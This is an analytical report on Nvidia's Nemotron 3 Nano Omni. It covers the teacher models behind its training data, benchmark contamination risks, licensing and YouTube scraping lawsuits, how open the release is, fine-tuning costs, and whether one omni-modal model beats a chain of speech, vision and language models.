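Like its vision encoder, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni as a whole is a student of other models, and it had many teachers:

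| Model | Developer | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Alibaba | Captions and questions for photographs, screens and documents |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | Answers and reasoning for charts, documents and diagrams |
| Qwen3-Omni | Alibaba | Descriptions of sounds and of video with sound |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Questions and answers based on descriptions or transcripts |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Moonshot | Examples of operating a computer |
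| GLM-4.1V | Zhipu | Step-by-step reasoning about images |
| DeepSeek-OCR | DeepSeek | Reading the text on a page |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 3 | OpenAI and Google | Filtering |

One version of Qwen3-VL contributed to nearly half of the samples in the model card's list of synthetic data. Nvidia used the closed models GPT-4o and Gemini mostly to select which samples to keep. It doesn't explain why, but companies with closed models commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their output. The card also lists GPT-4o mini for two small datasets, with about 33,000 samples in total, without giving its role. The Decoder notes that training on other models' output is common but that most developers are less open about it.

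Nvidia's document project shows how a teacher model's habits get into the training data. When Nvidia made the teacher, Qwen3-VL, answer in a fixed JSON format, the model spent part of its reasoning on how to fill in the format. A student model would have learned to do the same, so Nvidia switched to free text. The student also sometimes stopped at the first relevant page it found, until Nvidia had the teacher scan the whole document before answering. Qwen models were poor at judging other Qwen models' output, and a judge model from another family found errors they had missed.

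The choice of teacher can also affect what a student is good at. In an earlier version of the vision encoder, switching from CLIP to SigLIP as a teacher affected document reading. But a student can outperform its teacher, because filtering removes some of the teacher's bad answers and reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whether or not a teacher would have given them. On MMLongBench-Doc, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni scores 57.5, while Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, one of its much larger teachers, scores 56.2. This is a favourable example, because Nvidia chose much of the training data to improve this particular score.

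Nemotron 3 Nano Omni learned partly from descriptions of video with sound generated by Qwen3-Omni, which is also the main model Nvidia compares it with. Nemotron narrowly beats Qwen3-Omni on DailyOmni and WorldSense. The training doesn't invalidate those scores, since the benchmarks have their own answers, but the lead is little evidence of how well Nvidia's method would work without Qwen3-Omni. The two models may also share mistakes, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation that an answer is right.

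### Training sets that share names with the tests

Several datasets in the card's synthetic list have the same names as benchmarks that Nvidia used to test the model:

| Name | Samples in the training list | Part used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 111,602 | Test |
| RefCOCO | 69,850 | Not given |
| DocVQA | 35,759 | Test; validation in one comparison |
| TextVQA | 34,602 | Validation |
| InfoVQA | 18,679 | Test |
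| GPQA | 7,657, as speech | "Diamond" questions, as text |

The same benchmark name can appear in the training data and the test results without the model having trained on the test questions. Benchmark creators often divide their data into a training split, a validation split for checking progress and a test split for the final score. Training on the first and testing on the last is normal, but it can still give a model an advantage over one that has never trained on that style of question. A high DocVQA score may therefore overstate how well the model will handle a company's own forms.

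Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Nothing Nvidia has published shows that this happened, but the card doesn't give enough information to rule it out. Nvidia doesn't say which split of each dataset it used, or whether it removed test images that might appear in other collections. RefCOCO, for example, uses photographs from COCO, which is a separate entry in the training list. Nvidia mentions a final "holdout" step in data cleaning, which may refer to removing test material, but doesn't explain it.

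GPQA is the least clear case because it is a test with no training split. It has only a few hundred questions, so the 7,657 spoken samples could be new questions in the same style or many versions of the originals. The model scores slightly lower on GPQA than its backbone does, so there is no sign of a benefit. It also scores slightly lower on TextVQA than its predecessor.

Nvidia compared document names to avoid adding MMLongBench-Doc's files to the training set, though this method can miss renamed files. It also found negligible overlap between its training questions and the benchmark's, and the questions that did overlap were about different documents. Nvidia argues that the early model's score of 26% suggests it hadn't memorised the benchmark, but this is weak evidence because the model was answering "Unanswerable" to almost everything.

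Nvidia also used this benchmark to decide what data to make next. It looked at which questions the model got wrong and wrote prompts to generate more training questions of those kinds. This is a legitimate way to improve a model, but it makes the final score a less independent measure of how well the model reads other documents.

### Opt-outs, licences and illegal content

EU law lets copyright holders opt out of text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Nvidia says it respected these opt-outs by following robots.txt files, in which websites tell automated programs what not to collect, "to the extent such signals reflect valid rights reservations". That condition leaves Nvidia to judge which signals are valid. Nvidia says it also filtered out data that rights holders had marked with usable metadata. The card doesn't report how much material either measure removed.

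In the US, a robots.txt file may have less legal force. Sookman (2025) describes a December 2025 New York ruling in a case against OpenAI. The judge decided that ignoring such a file doesn't violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) ban on getting around technical protection for copyrighted works.

Nvidia says its training data combines public academic datasets, licensed material, its own collections and synthetic labels. It allows commercial use of the model and says it followed the datasets' licence terms, but it doesn't list a licence for each source. A company that wants to check a dataset's terms would have to look them up itself, which it can't do for sources the model card doesn't name.

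Nvidia also says it scanned all its image datasets for child sexual abuse material and kept the results for each one, though it hasn't published them. It says more generally that it scanned the training datasets for illegal content, but doesn't explain how it checked video. Two other models flagged threats, hate speech, criminal planning and other harmful material for removal.

### Lawsuits over online video

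The lawsuits over Nvidia's use of YouTube mainly concern Cosmos, a different Nvidia model that works with video. They matter because YouTube is also a large source for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, and Nvidia doesn't explain how it obtained those videos.

In an early case, the YouTube creator David Millette sued Nvidia for unjust enrichment and unfair competition (Cole, 2024, *Nvidia Sued for Scraping YouTube After 404 Media Investigation*). A group of creators, including the company behind the channel h3h3 Productions, filed another suit on 26 November 2025. They allege that Nvidia illegally bypassed YouTube's protections to collect millions of videos (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI*).

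The dispute depends on what those protections do. Nvidia argues that the DMCA bans getting around controls on access to a work, but not controls that only prevent copying. Law360's *Ted Entertainment, Inc. et al v. Nvidia Corporation* reports that Nvidia asked the court to dismiss the case on this ground in February 2026. Nvidia did so again in April, after the creators amended their claims, according to MLex's *Nvidia moves to dismiss amended US DMCA claims over YouTube scraping* (2026).

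Judges have since let similar suits go ahead against other companies. A California judge found it plausible that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections (Atkins, 2026, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*). In a case against Apple, another California judge held that YouTube's measures restrict access even though anyone can watch the videos (TechCentral.ie, *Lawsuit against Apple over scraping YouTube videos to go ahead*). A New York judge allowed a suit against the video company Runway to continue (Lidgett, 2026, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*).

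These decisions weaken Nvidia's argument but don't settle it, because they concern only whether the cases can proceed and don't bind the judge in Nvidia's case, which was still pending in October 2026. *Nvidia Brass Face Suit Over AI Training Using Pirated Works* (Perera, 2026) reports that shareholders have also sued Nvidia's leaders in Illinois over claims that the company trained its models on pirated books, videos and speech recordings.

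## What was released and whether the model can be rebuilt

Nvidia has published the finished model, a good deal of code and a small part of the training data. That is enough to run and adapt the model, but not to check everything it learned from or repeat Nvidia's training. Publishing all the training data would settle many of the questions about it.

### What Nvidia published

*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* lists the contents of the release:

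| Part | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The finished model in BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 | Versions from earlier training stages |
| Training data | Nemotron-Image-Training-v3, about 6.9 million samples | Most of the image data, and the audio and video data |
| Supervised training | Code for Megatron-Bridge, Nvidia's training software | The full data to run it on |
| Reinforcement learning | A guide for NeMo-RL, Nvidia's RL software | Most of the prompts |
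| Data generation | Example pipelines, including the one for long documents | Pipelines for much of the other data |

The image dataset amounts to about 2% of the 354.6 million samples listed on Nvidia's model card, and about 10% of the 70.1 million image samples. At the card's average of 2,600 tokens per image sample, it would contain about 18 billion tokens, or 2.5% of the total tokens. Nvidia used 9.35 million samples, more than the dataset contains, just to prepare the vision projector.

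Nvidia's release contains no audio or video datasets, so anyone who wants that data has to get it from the original sources. The model card links to MiraData and LAION-DISCO-12M, but the latter is only a list of music on YouTube, so users would have to obtain the recordings separately. The card lists Granary and SIFT-50M as private, but Nvidia has published a dataset called Granary, and Amazon one called SIFT-50M, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data. These may differ from the versions used in training.

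Nvidia's earlier Nemotron VLM Dataset v2 is also available. It added about 8.1 million samples, including 829,201 questions about video. Nvidia built the new model's visual training on its predecessor's data, so some of these questions may have been used to train both models.

### How Nvidia describes the release

The technical report accurately describes the release as including only "portions of the training data and codebase", and The Decoder also described it as partial. On its developer blog, however, Nvidia promises "full access to weights, datasets, and training recipes", and in a forum post, *Introducing Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, it calls the model "Fully open".

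The blog's section on open datasets gives figures of 127 billion tokens and 124 million examples, which measure how much data Nvidia trained on rather than how much anyone can download. Nvidia has been far more open with text than with audio, images and video, despite claiming "the same level of openness across text, audio, image, and video". With Nemotron 3 Nano and Super, it released more than 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 40 million samples for later training.

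### What the licence allows

The blog lists the model's licence as the NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License, but the model card lists it as the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement. The Agreement governs the downloaded model, because the card accompanies the weights and states the terms for using them. Nvidia's page for the hosted version also lists the Agreement, with separate terms for the trial service.

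The mix-up makes little practical difference, because the Nemotron licence (Nvidia, 2025) and the Agreement (Nvidia, 2026) have the same terms apart from the name and a line of attribution. A third, similarly named licence, the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement (Nvidia, 2025), doesn't apply to this model.

The main terms of the Open Model Agreement are:

- **Use.** Anyone may use the model commercially, free of charge and with no end date. Nvidia claims no ownership of the output.
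- **Changes.** Users may modify the model and distribute their versions under additional or different terms. A company could therefore sell a version trained on invoices without publishing its weights.
- **Redistribution.** Anyone who passes the model on has to include the licence and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. If the model comes with a "NOTICE" file, modified versions also need a line crediting Nvidia.
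- **Termination.** A user who sues anyone for patent or copyright infringement by the model or its output loses the licence on the day of filing.
- **Liability.** Nvidia gives no warranty that the model is free of infringement. Users have to cover Nvidia against third-party claims that arise from their use of the model, their distribution of it or its output.

The termination clause applies even when Nvidia isn't the defendant. Suppose a news publisher uses the model to caption its archive, then sues a competitor, alleging that a summary the competitor produced with the same model infringes its copyright. The publisher would lose its right to use the model.

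The liability clause is also broader than the one in Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, which requires such protection only from people who offer their own warranty or support. Lawsuits over Nvidia's use of online video are pending, so a company should have a lawyer read this clause before putting the model into a product.

The Agreement covers models, software and documentation, but its definition of the licensed work doesn't mention datasets. Nvidia calls the image data "permissively released". Anyone reusing it should check the dataset's own terms, including any that apply to individual images.

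The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 28 May that Nvidia would use a different licence for future Nemotron releases, OpenMDW-1.1, which can cover a model, its code, its documentation and its data together. The announcement doesn't change the terms of existing releases. Dell's model catalogue lists Nvidia's *Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-30B-A3B-Reasoning-FP8* under the Open Model Agreement.

### How the release compares with published standards

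The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. The definition requires a developer to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, all on approved terms. The developer doesn't have to release all the data, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and must say where to get any data that is public or for sale.

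Nemotron 3 Nano Omni falls short mainly on that description. The model card counts 1,395 dataset entries but names only about 90 sources, which supply roughly 30% of the samples. Nvidia's own licence is another obstacle, since the Open Source Initiative doesn't appear to have approved it.

The Model Openness Framework, a 2024 scheme from the Linux Foundation's AI group, sorts model releases into three classes. Class III requires the weights, the architecture and documentation. Class II adds code for training, testing and running the model, and Class I adds the datasets and the code that prepared them. Nvidia's release contains most of what Class III requires and much of what Class II adds, but it is far from Class I. The framework also requires open licences, so Nvidia's terms could count against the release here too.

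Developers vary widely in how much of a model they release. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3-Omni without its training data or training code. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, released the weights, training data and training code for Molmo, which reads text and images.

| | Qwen3-Omni | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Text, images, video, audio | Text, images, video, audio | Text, images |
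| Licence for the weights | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia's own | Apache 2.0 |
| Training code | No | Partly | Yes |
| Training data | No | About 2% of samples | The institute's own datasets |

Nvidia's release is much more informative than Alibaba's, although Alibaba's licence is simpler. Even Molmo isn't fully open, because its original vision encoder came from OpenAI, which never released the encoder's training images.

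### Running and fine-tuning it

The release fully supports running the model and largely supports fine-tuning it. The Megatron-Bridge documentation, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, covers full fine-tuning and LoRA, using either images with text or video with sound. Full fine-tuning can adjust all the parameters, while LoRA leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of extra ones.

The choice has a large effect on memory. Full fine-tuning with common settings takes about 16 bytes per parameter:

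31 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 500 GB

A server with eight H100 chips has 640 GB of memory, which leaves little room for the data that passes through the model. LoRA needs the 62 GB of BF16 weights plus a modest amount for the extra parameters and the examples, so it is more practical for most companies.

Reinforcement learning has narrower support. The current recipes in the *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* guide to NeMo-RL cover only images and text, and Nvidia describes video and audio as "follow-up work". One recipe, which uses questions about pictures of simple shapes, runs on a single server with eight chips. Some training files made with older versions of the software won't load in the current one, so users have to recreate them from the published BF16 weights.

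A company with its own invoices and answers therefore has what it needs to train the model to read invoices better. But it would have to extend Nvidia's recipes before using reinforcement learning to improve how the model follows a conversation on video.

### Checking what it learned from

An outsider can inspect the 6.9 million published samples, look up the named public sources and study the example pipelines. They can use these to show that a given item was in the training data, but can rarely rule an item out.

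A photographer who finds a picture in Nemotron-Image-Training-v3 has strong evidence that Nvidia used it, but not finding it there means very little, because about 90% of the image samples are unpublished. Musicians could search the links in LAION-DISCO-12M for their work, but video makers have no such list for the 3.2 million YouTube samples on the model card.

The same gap limits checks for contamination. A researcher could compare the published images with the test questions for DocVQA or ChartQA. A match would be a reason to distrust the score, but finding none wouldn't rule out contamination.

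The most useful addition since April is a summary of training content that Nvidia published in August 2026. EU law requires such summaries for general-purpose AI models. It lists github.com and youtube.com as the most relevant sites where Nvidia gathered data with crawlers (programs that automatically collect web pages and files). This is the clearest indication so far of how Nvidia obtained its YouTube videos, although the summary doesn't identify any channels or videos.

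Nvidia also confirms in the summary that it bought licences for text, images, video and audio, but does not name the sellers. It puts the audio and the video at between 10,000 and 1 million hours each, a range too wide to be very useful.

The summary covers the whole Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family. Nvidia marks the images, audio and video as applying only to the omni-modal model, but many other entries don't show which model used them. The model card already listed the large public collections of images, video and music that the summary names. The summary lists Granary among third-party datasets, while the developer blog calls it "NVIDIA Granary". An auditor would need a list of all 1,395 dataset entries, with the version and the part of each that Nvidia used.

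### Training it again

Developers can repeat Nvidia's training method on other data but not the original training run, although Nvidia writes on its blog that they "can reproduce the training".

The technical report includes many details that would help someone rebuild the model, such as the order of the training stages, the learning rates, the batch sizes and the mix of data types. The main thing missing is the data itself, and Nvidia also doesn't explain its changes to the RL algorithm.

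The ready-made training recipe is much smaller than the original run. The default settings in *Stage 0*, Nvidia's guide to supervised fine-tuning, are sequences of 4,096 tokens and Valor32k, a public set of about 32,000 captioned videos. "Stage 0" here refers to supervised fine-tuning in general, not the first of the seven stages in the technical report. Nvidia's own stages used sequences of 16,384 to 262,144 tokens and 434 million samples. Nvidia calls this set of recipes the "cookbook view" and refers readers to other guides for the underlying code.

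Hardware is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Nvidia used 32 to 128 nodes of H100 chips for supervised training. With the usual eight chips per node, that is 256 to 1,024 chips. A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computing:

6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × 3 billion × 467 billion ≈ 8.4 × 10²¹ operations

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at this precision. If the encoders and long sequences triple the work, and the chips reach only a tenth of their top speed, the seven stages would take about 70,000 chip-hours, or just under six days on 64 nodes. This rough estimate leaves out failed runs and reinforcement learning, but it suggests that a well-funded university or company could afford the computing if it had the data.

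That estimate assumes that the rebuilder starts with Nvidia's finished backbone and encoders. Training the backbone too would require processing another 25 trillion tokens, more than 50 times as many. The backbone's training data is also only partly public. The guide to its supervised training uses an open subset of the original examples, and Nvidia warns that "Results will differ from the benchmarks in the tech report."

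A team could realistically build a similar model. It could start from the published backbone and encoders, combine the released images with public video and speech, and use the same open-weight teacher models to write new questions and answers. It would have to choose its own sources, filters and proportions within each data type, and any of these could change the result. If the new model scored lower than Nvidia's, the team could not tell whether its own choices or the lack of the unpublished data caused the difference.

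## Choosing between one model and a chain of separate models

People considering Nemotron 3 Nano Omni often already run a speech recogniser, a vision model and a language model one after another, and have to decide whether to replace them with a single model. Nvidia writes in its post for developers that it built the model "to replace fragmented vision-language-audio stacks".

### Why one model might work better

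Nvidia gives three reasons in its launch announcement: repeated model calls add delay, context gets lost between models, and costs and errors build up.

In a chain, the recogniser and the vision model can run at the same time, but the language model has to wait for both:

wait = max(speech, vision) + language model

Speech recognition is rarely the slow step in a chain of models. In *Which speech recognition models deliver the lowest word error rates* (2026), Nvidia reports a speech recognition delay of 0.04 seconds for one stream and 0.067 seconds for 64 simultaneous streams in its voice-agent design. The vision model usually takes longer because it has to process the pictures and then write a description, token by token, before the language model can start, whereas a single model can skip the description.

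A chain also loses much of its context in the description. Suppose a vision model describes a settings page and leaves out a greyed-out button. The customer then says, "It won't let me click it." The language model receives those words but no mention of the button, and it can't get the missing detail unless the developer has programmed a second call to the vision model.

Errors build up in a chain because the final answer may depend on every model. If three models are each correct 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are correct only 86% of the time (0.95³). But a single model still has to recognise the words, read the screen and draw a conclusion. Combining these steps improves accuracy only if the model makes fewer mistakes in them or can use one input to correct another. For example, a "Sync" button on the screen could show that the customer said "sync" and not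 "sink". A chain can make the same correction if its description of the screen mentions the button.

Nvidia presents Nemotron 3 Nano Omni as one part of a larger system, a sub-agent that interprets pictures and sound while Nemotron 3 Super carries out frequent actions and Nemotron 3 Ultra does the complex planning. Such a system is still a chain of models, because the planning model receives only the text that Nano Omni writes. If that text leaves out a detail such as a greyed-out button, the planning model has to work without it.

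Some agents don't need a chain of three models in the first place. The chief executive of H Company, which built a computer-use agent on Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, says in Nvidia's announcement that useful agents can't wait seconds for a model to interpret a screen. But an agent that only reads screens and clicks doesn't need sound, so the alternative is an ordinary vision-language model, which already handles images and text together.

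### What the ninefold figure compares

Nvidia's best-known number for the model is a ninefold gain in throughput, the total number of tokens a chip generates per second for all its users. The title of the launch announcement describes this as "up to 9x More Efficient AI Agents". *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* measures the gain against Qwen3-Omni, which is also a single omni-modal model, so the figure doesn't show what a company would gain by replacing a chain of separate models.

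Both models ran on one B200 chip, and each user received 50 tokens per second. The input was a video of 512 frames with 50 tokens of text, and the output was 8,000 tokens. With 32 document images instead of the video, the gain was 7.5-fold. (The developer post gives 9.2 and 7.4.)

Several choices in this test affect the result:

- **Compression.** Nemotron ran in 4-bit NVFP4 and Qwen3-Omni in 8-bit FP8, so part of the gain may come from the number format.
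- **Video pruning.** Nvidia set Efficient Video Sampling to drop half of the video tokens. It doesn't mention any similar pruning for Qwen3-Omni.
- **Long answers.** At 50 tokens per second, an answer of 8,000 tokens takes 160 seconds. A model that reports what is on a screen may need only 100 tokens, so the time it takes to process the input matters much more.
- **Many users.** For a single user, Nemotron generates tokens only 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast as Qwen3-Omni.

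The report's comparison with the model's predecessor, Nemotron Nano V2 VL, is slightly more useful here. The predecessor can't process sound, so a company using it for calls would need a separate speech recogniser. The new model has three times the predecessor's throughput at the same speed per user. However, the company could get most of that gain by keeping its recogniser and using the new model only for pictures and text, because the gain comes from a faster model rather than from having fewer models.

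The report doesn't compare accuracy with a chain either. Its audio and video tests compare Nemotron only with other single models.

### When a transcript is enough

The best evidence on this choice comes from studies of speech. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines what a transcript leaves out as:

surplus = *I*(*A*; *Y*) − *I*(*T*; *Y*)

Here *A* is the recording, *T* is its transcript and *Y* is the correct answer. *I*(*A*; *Y*) measures how much information the recording contains about the answer, and *I*(*T*; *Y*) does the same for the transcript. The surplus, *I*(*A*; *Y*) − *I*(*T*; *Y*), is close to zero when the question is which product a caller bought, but may be large when the question is whether the caller was being sarcastic.

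The recogniser makes the transcript from the recording alone, so a model that receives the recording has, in principle, at least as much information as one that receives the transcript. Only testing can show whether it uses any extra information.

Billa compared four speech models with chains that began with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five tasks with clean recordings. The chain in the table combines the large version of Whisper with the language model Qwen2.5-7B.

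| Task | Chain | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 85.0 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 83.6 |
| Positive or negative opinion | 88.5 | 85.3 | 82.2 | 82.0 | 89.7 |
| Common-sense questions | 79.3 | 70.5 | 62.8 | 61.1 | 80.2 |
| Emotion in TV dialogue | 51.8 | 39.8 | 43.6 | 30.2 | 51.9 |
| Sarcasm in TV dialogue | 60.0 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 68.1 |

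The chain beat all three open models on the first four tasks, including emotion, where a model that receives the sound should have an advantage. Direct access to the sound seemed to help much only on sarcasm, and only for Gemini, a closed model from Google.

These scores don't isolate the effect of the chain, because Qwen2.5-7B may simply be a better language model than those inside the open speech models. Billa therefore also built three chains that each used the same language model as one of the speech models, and measured how often the two gave the same answer. The measure is Cohen's kappa:

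*κ* = (*p* − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

Here *p* is the share of matching answers and *p*₀ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Ultravox and its matching chain each scored 0.93 on news topics and 0.78 on common-sense questions, where neither was significantly more accurate. When both chose the wrong news topic, they chose the same wrong one 96% of the time, and in 81% of those cases the transcript was correct. Those mistakes came from the language model, so better sound processing would not have prevented them.

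Qwen2-Audio's answers agreed less with those of its matching chain, and hardly at all on sarcasm (0.05). It scored close to chance on that task, so processing sound differently had not made it more accurate.

The chain was less affected by noise. When other voices were as loud as the speaker, Gemini's score on the opinion task fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, while the chain's fell by only 2.6 points. Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead of the chain to 5.6 behind. That result may not apply to Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, because its audio encoder comes from a recogniser that Nvidia also trained on a very large amount of speech. Nvidia hasn't published the model's error rates at different noise levels.

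Billa concludes that speech models are "expensive cascades" (chains) in most deployed uses. That is a broad claim to base on four older models. The recordings for the first three tasks also used artificial voices, which are easy to transcribe and have little natural expression. But the study shows that a model can receive tone of voice and still fail to use it.

Chains that include video have had less testing. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues described earlier, a transcript gave a larger model most of the benefit of sound. Pipal and colleagues found that Nemotron did better with the video itself than with text taken from it. Neither study tested a full chain in which a vision model describes the pictures for a separate language model.

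A single model can also make mistakes because it receives both sound and picture. *AVI-Bench* (2026) found that omni-modal models remained prone to hallucination when the two conflicted. It also tested models with one of the two inputs removed. On general questions about video, removing the soundtrack changed Qwen2.5-Omni's score by only 0.6 points.

### Transcription errors

Nemotron's audio encoder comes from Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v2, so comparing the two models shows whether the larger one makes fewer transcription errors. Nvidia tested Parakeet on the same eight collections of English speech. The figures are word error rates in per cent.

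| Collection | Parakeet alone | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
|---|---|---|
| AMI (meetings) | 11.16 | 11.09 |
| Earnings22 (company earnings calls) | 11.15 | 11.27 |
| GigaSpeech (podcasts and online video) | 9.74 | 9.66 |
| LibriSpeech, clean (audiobooks) | 1.69 | 1.57 |
| LibriSpeech, other (harder audiobooks) | 3.19 | 2.96 |
| SPGISpeech (company earnings calls) | 2.17 | 1.98 |
| TED-LIUM (talks) | 3.38 | 3.44 |
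| VoxPopuli (European Parliament) | 5.95 | 5.60 |
| Average | 6.05 | 5.95 |

The average difference between Nemotron and Parakeet is one wrong word in a thousand. Nemotron is better on six of the eight collections, but never by more than 0.35 points. A chain that starts with Parakeet would therefore begin with almost the same number of wrong words.

Parakeet is also smaller, with 600 million parameters against Nemotron's 31 billion, and needs as little as 2 gigabytes of memory to load. When it processes 128 recordings at once, it transcribes 3,380 seconds (about 56 minutes) of speech per second. A company that needs only English transcripts has little reason to use the omni-modal model.

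### What the model doesn't support

Nvidia's page for the hosted version lists several functions that the model doesn't support. A chain can add a specialist model for most of them.

| Function | What a chain could use |
|---|---|
| Separating speakers | A model that labels who is speaking, such as Nemotron 3 Diarization |
| Translating speech | A speech translation model, or a recogniser followed by a text translator |
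| Speech in languages other than English | A multilingual recogniser |
| Live sound or video | For sound, a streaming recogniser, which transcribes while someone is still talking |
| Timestamps linking sound and picture | The recogniser's word times, matched with the frame times in the video file |

The model can sometimes perform functions that are "not supported". For example, it coped with German news videos in the tests by Pipal and colleagues. But a company that depends on one of these functions has no promise from Nvidia that it will work.

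A chain also lets developers replace one part at a time. If a better speech recogniser comes out, they can swap it in and check a sample of transcripts without changing the vision and language models. To improve a single model's transcription, they have to fine-tune it or wait for a new version, and either could also change how it reads documents.

The transcript from a chain of models also helps a supervisor trace errors. If a report lists a promised refund of $50, the supervisor can check the transcript against the recording and find that the speech recogniser wrote "fifty" where the employee said "fifteen". Nemotron can also write a transcript, but as a separate output. The transcript might contain "fifteen" while the answer contains "fifty", and comparing the two wouldn't show how the model arrived at its answer.

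Developers who chain separate models have to write the program that passes text between them, match up the timestamps, and handle cases where one model fails. Nvidia is right that a single model makes this simpler.

### What Nvidia released next

If Nvidia had settled on one model for everything, its later models would presumably accept all four kinds of input. At least two of the models it released in October 2026 don't appear to:

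| Model | Text | Images | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni (April) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (15 October) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe (28 October) | Instructions | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is much larger, with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. Nvidia (2026) makes the same kind of argument for it as for the omni-modal model: a team no longer has to run separate text and vision-language models or pass context between them. This argument covers only text and pictures. To use the speech in a video, Super VL would need a separate speech recogniser, so the team would again be running a chain of models.

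Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe detects speech, transcribes it, labels the speakers and answers questions in one pass. Older systems do these tasks in separate steps, as Dotson (2026) explains in *Nvidia releases all-in-one adaptable Nemotron 3.5 audio transcription and translation model*. Transcribe handles 40 languages and up to eight speakers, so it fills several of the gaps in the omni-modal model.

According to Diario TI's *Nvidia anuncia Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, un modelo abierto de transcripción*, Transcribe gives a time for every word and has an average word error rate of 5.33% in English, compared with Nemotron 3 Nano Omni's 5.95%. It accepts recordings of up to one hour but not live sound. (Dotson writes that it can answer questions about 100 hours of audio, but that figure seems to come from a speed test with 30-second clips.)

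Transcribe provides some of the best support for Nvidia's general argument, because it shows that a model combining closely related tasks can outperform a model built for just one of them. InfoCity's *Nvidia представила открытую ИИ-модель Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe для распознавания речи* (2026) reports that Transcribe slightly outperformed Nemotron 3 Diarization, Nvidia's specialist model for telling speakers apart, in a test covering 21 languages. On recordings of people talking over each other, Transcribe missed 8.32% of the words, while the median for the other systems was about 31%.

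Fine-tuning Transcribe on medical dictation cut its error rate from 22.44% to 12.17%, Diario TI reports, but a specialised medical model was still better at the names of drugs and diagnoses. The fine-tuned version also became slightly worse at general English.

Nvidia still offers separate speech recognisers, including two streaming models of 600 million parameters each, one for English and one for 40 combinations of language and region. It recommends both for live transcription in *What is the best open-source streaming speech recognition model* (2026). It has retired some older specialised models, including the hosted version of *canary-1b-asr*, a speech recognition and translation model.

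### Working through a support call

Suppose a software company has a recording of a ten-minute support call in English, during which the customer shared a full-HD screen. The company wants a short report on what went wrong and what the employee promised.

The company has to cut the recording into five clips because Nvidia limits video input for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni to two minutes. At one frame per second, each clip takes about 19,000 tokens, including 1,500 for sound. The model writes notes on each clip and then, in a sixth call, combines the notes into a report. So even the single-model design makes repeated calls and passes text between them.

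In the chain, Parakeet transcribes the whole call. A vision model describes the same five clips without sound, and a language model writes the report from the transcript and the descriptions. Nemotron can serve as both the vision model and the language model to keep the comparison fair.

Nvidia's separate measurements allow a rough estimate of delay. With NVFP4 and without Efficient Video Sampling, 512 frames took 5.6 seconds to process, so 120 frames should take about 1.3 seconds. The estimate assumes 500 output tokens per second, with reasoning off. It allows 200 tokens of notes per clip for the single model and 600 tokens of description for the chain, because the chain's vision model works without the speech that would show which details matter.

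| Step | One model | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the call | – | 0.2 s |
| Process five clips | 6.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Write notes or descriptions | 2.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Write the report | 0.6 s | 0.7 s |
| Total | 9.1 s | 13.4 s |

Decoding full-HD video would add time to both. The chain is about four seconds slower, almost entirely because of the longer descriptions. That would matter to someone waiting for an answer, but not to a company that processes its calls overnight. If the company wanted help during the call, it couldn't use the omni-modal model anyway, because the model doesn't support live sound.

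**Errors.** At 150 words per minute, the call contains 1,500 words. The average error rates imply 89 wrong words for Nemotron and 91 for Parakeet. If the call is as hard to transcribe as the AMI meetings, the numbers are 166 and 167. The choice between the designs therefore depends much more on what the company wants to know:

| Question | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What did the employee promise? | Chain | The answer is in the words, and a supervisor can check them |
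| Who interrupted whom? | Chain, with speaker labels | Nemotron doesn't support separating speakers |
| What was the error code? | Either | Both need a full-size still image, because video frames are too small for fine print |
| Did an alert sound before the program froze? | One model, after testing | A transcript normally leaves out the alert |
| Was the customer frustrated? | Unclear | Tone should help, but Billa's results show that models may not use it |
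| Which setting did the customer mean by "this one"? | Unclear | One model receives the words and pictures together, while a chain can look up the frame at that exact time |

**Cost.** DeepInfra's *Nemotron-3.5-ASR-Streaming-Multilingual-0.6b* lists a price of $0.00020 per minute for a recogniser the same size as Parakeet, or $20 for 10,000 ten-minute calls. Assuming the chip for the other steps rents for $4 an hour and handles one call at a time, those calls would cost about $100 with one model and $170 with the chain, including the recogniser. Handling many calls at once would lower both figures. At one to two cents per call, the time staff spend correcting reports will probably matter more.

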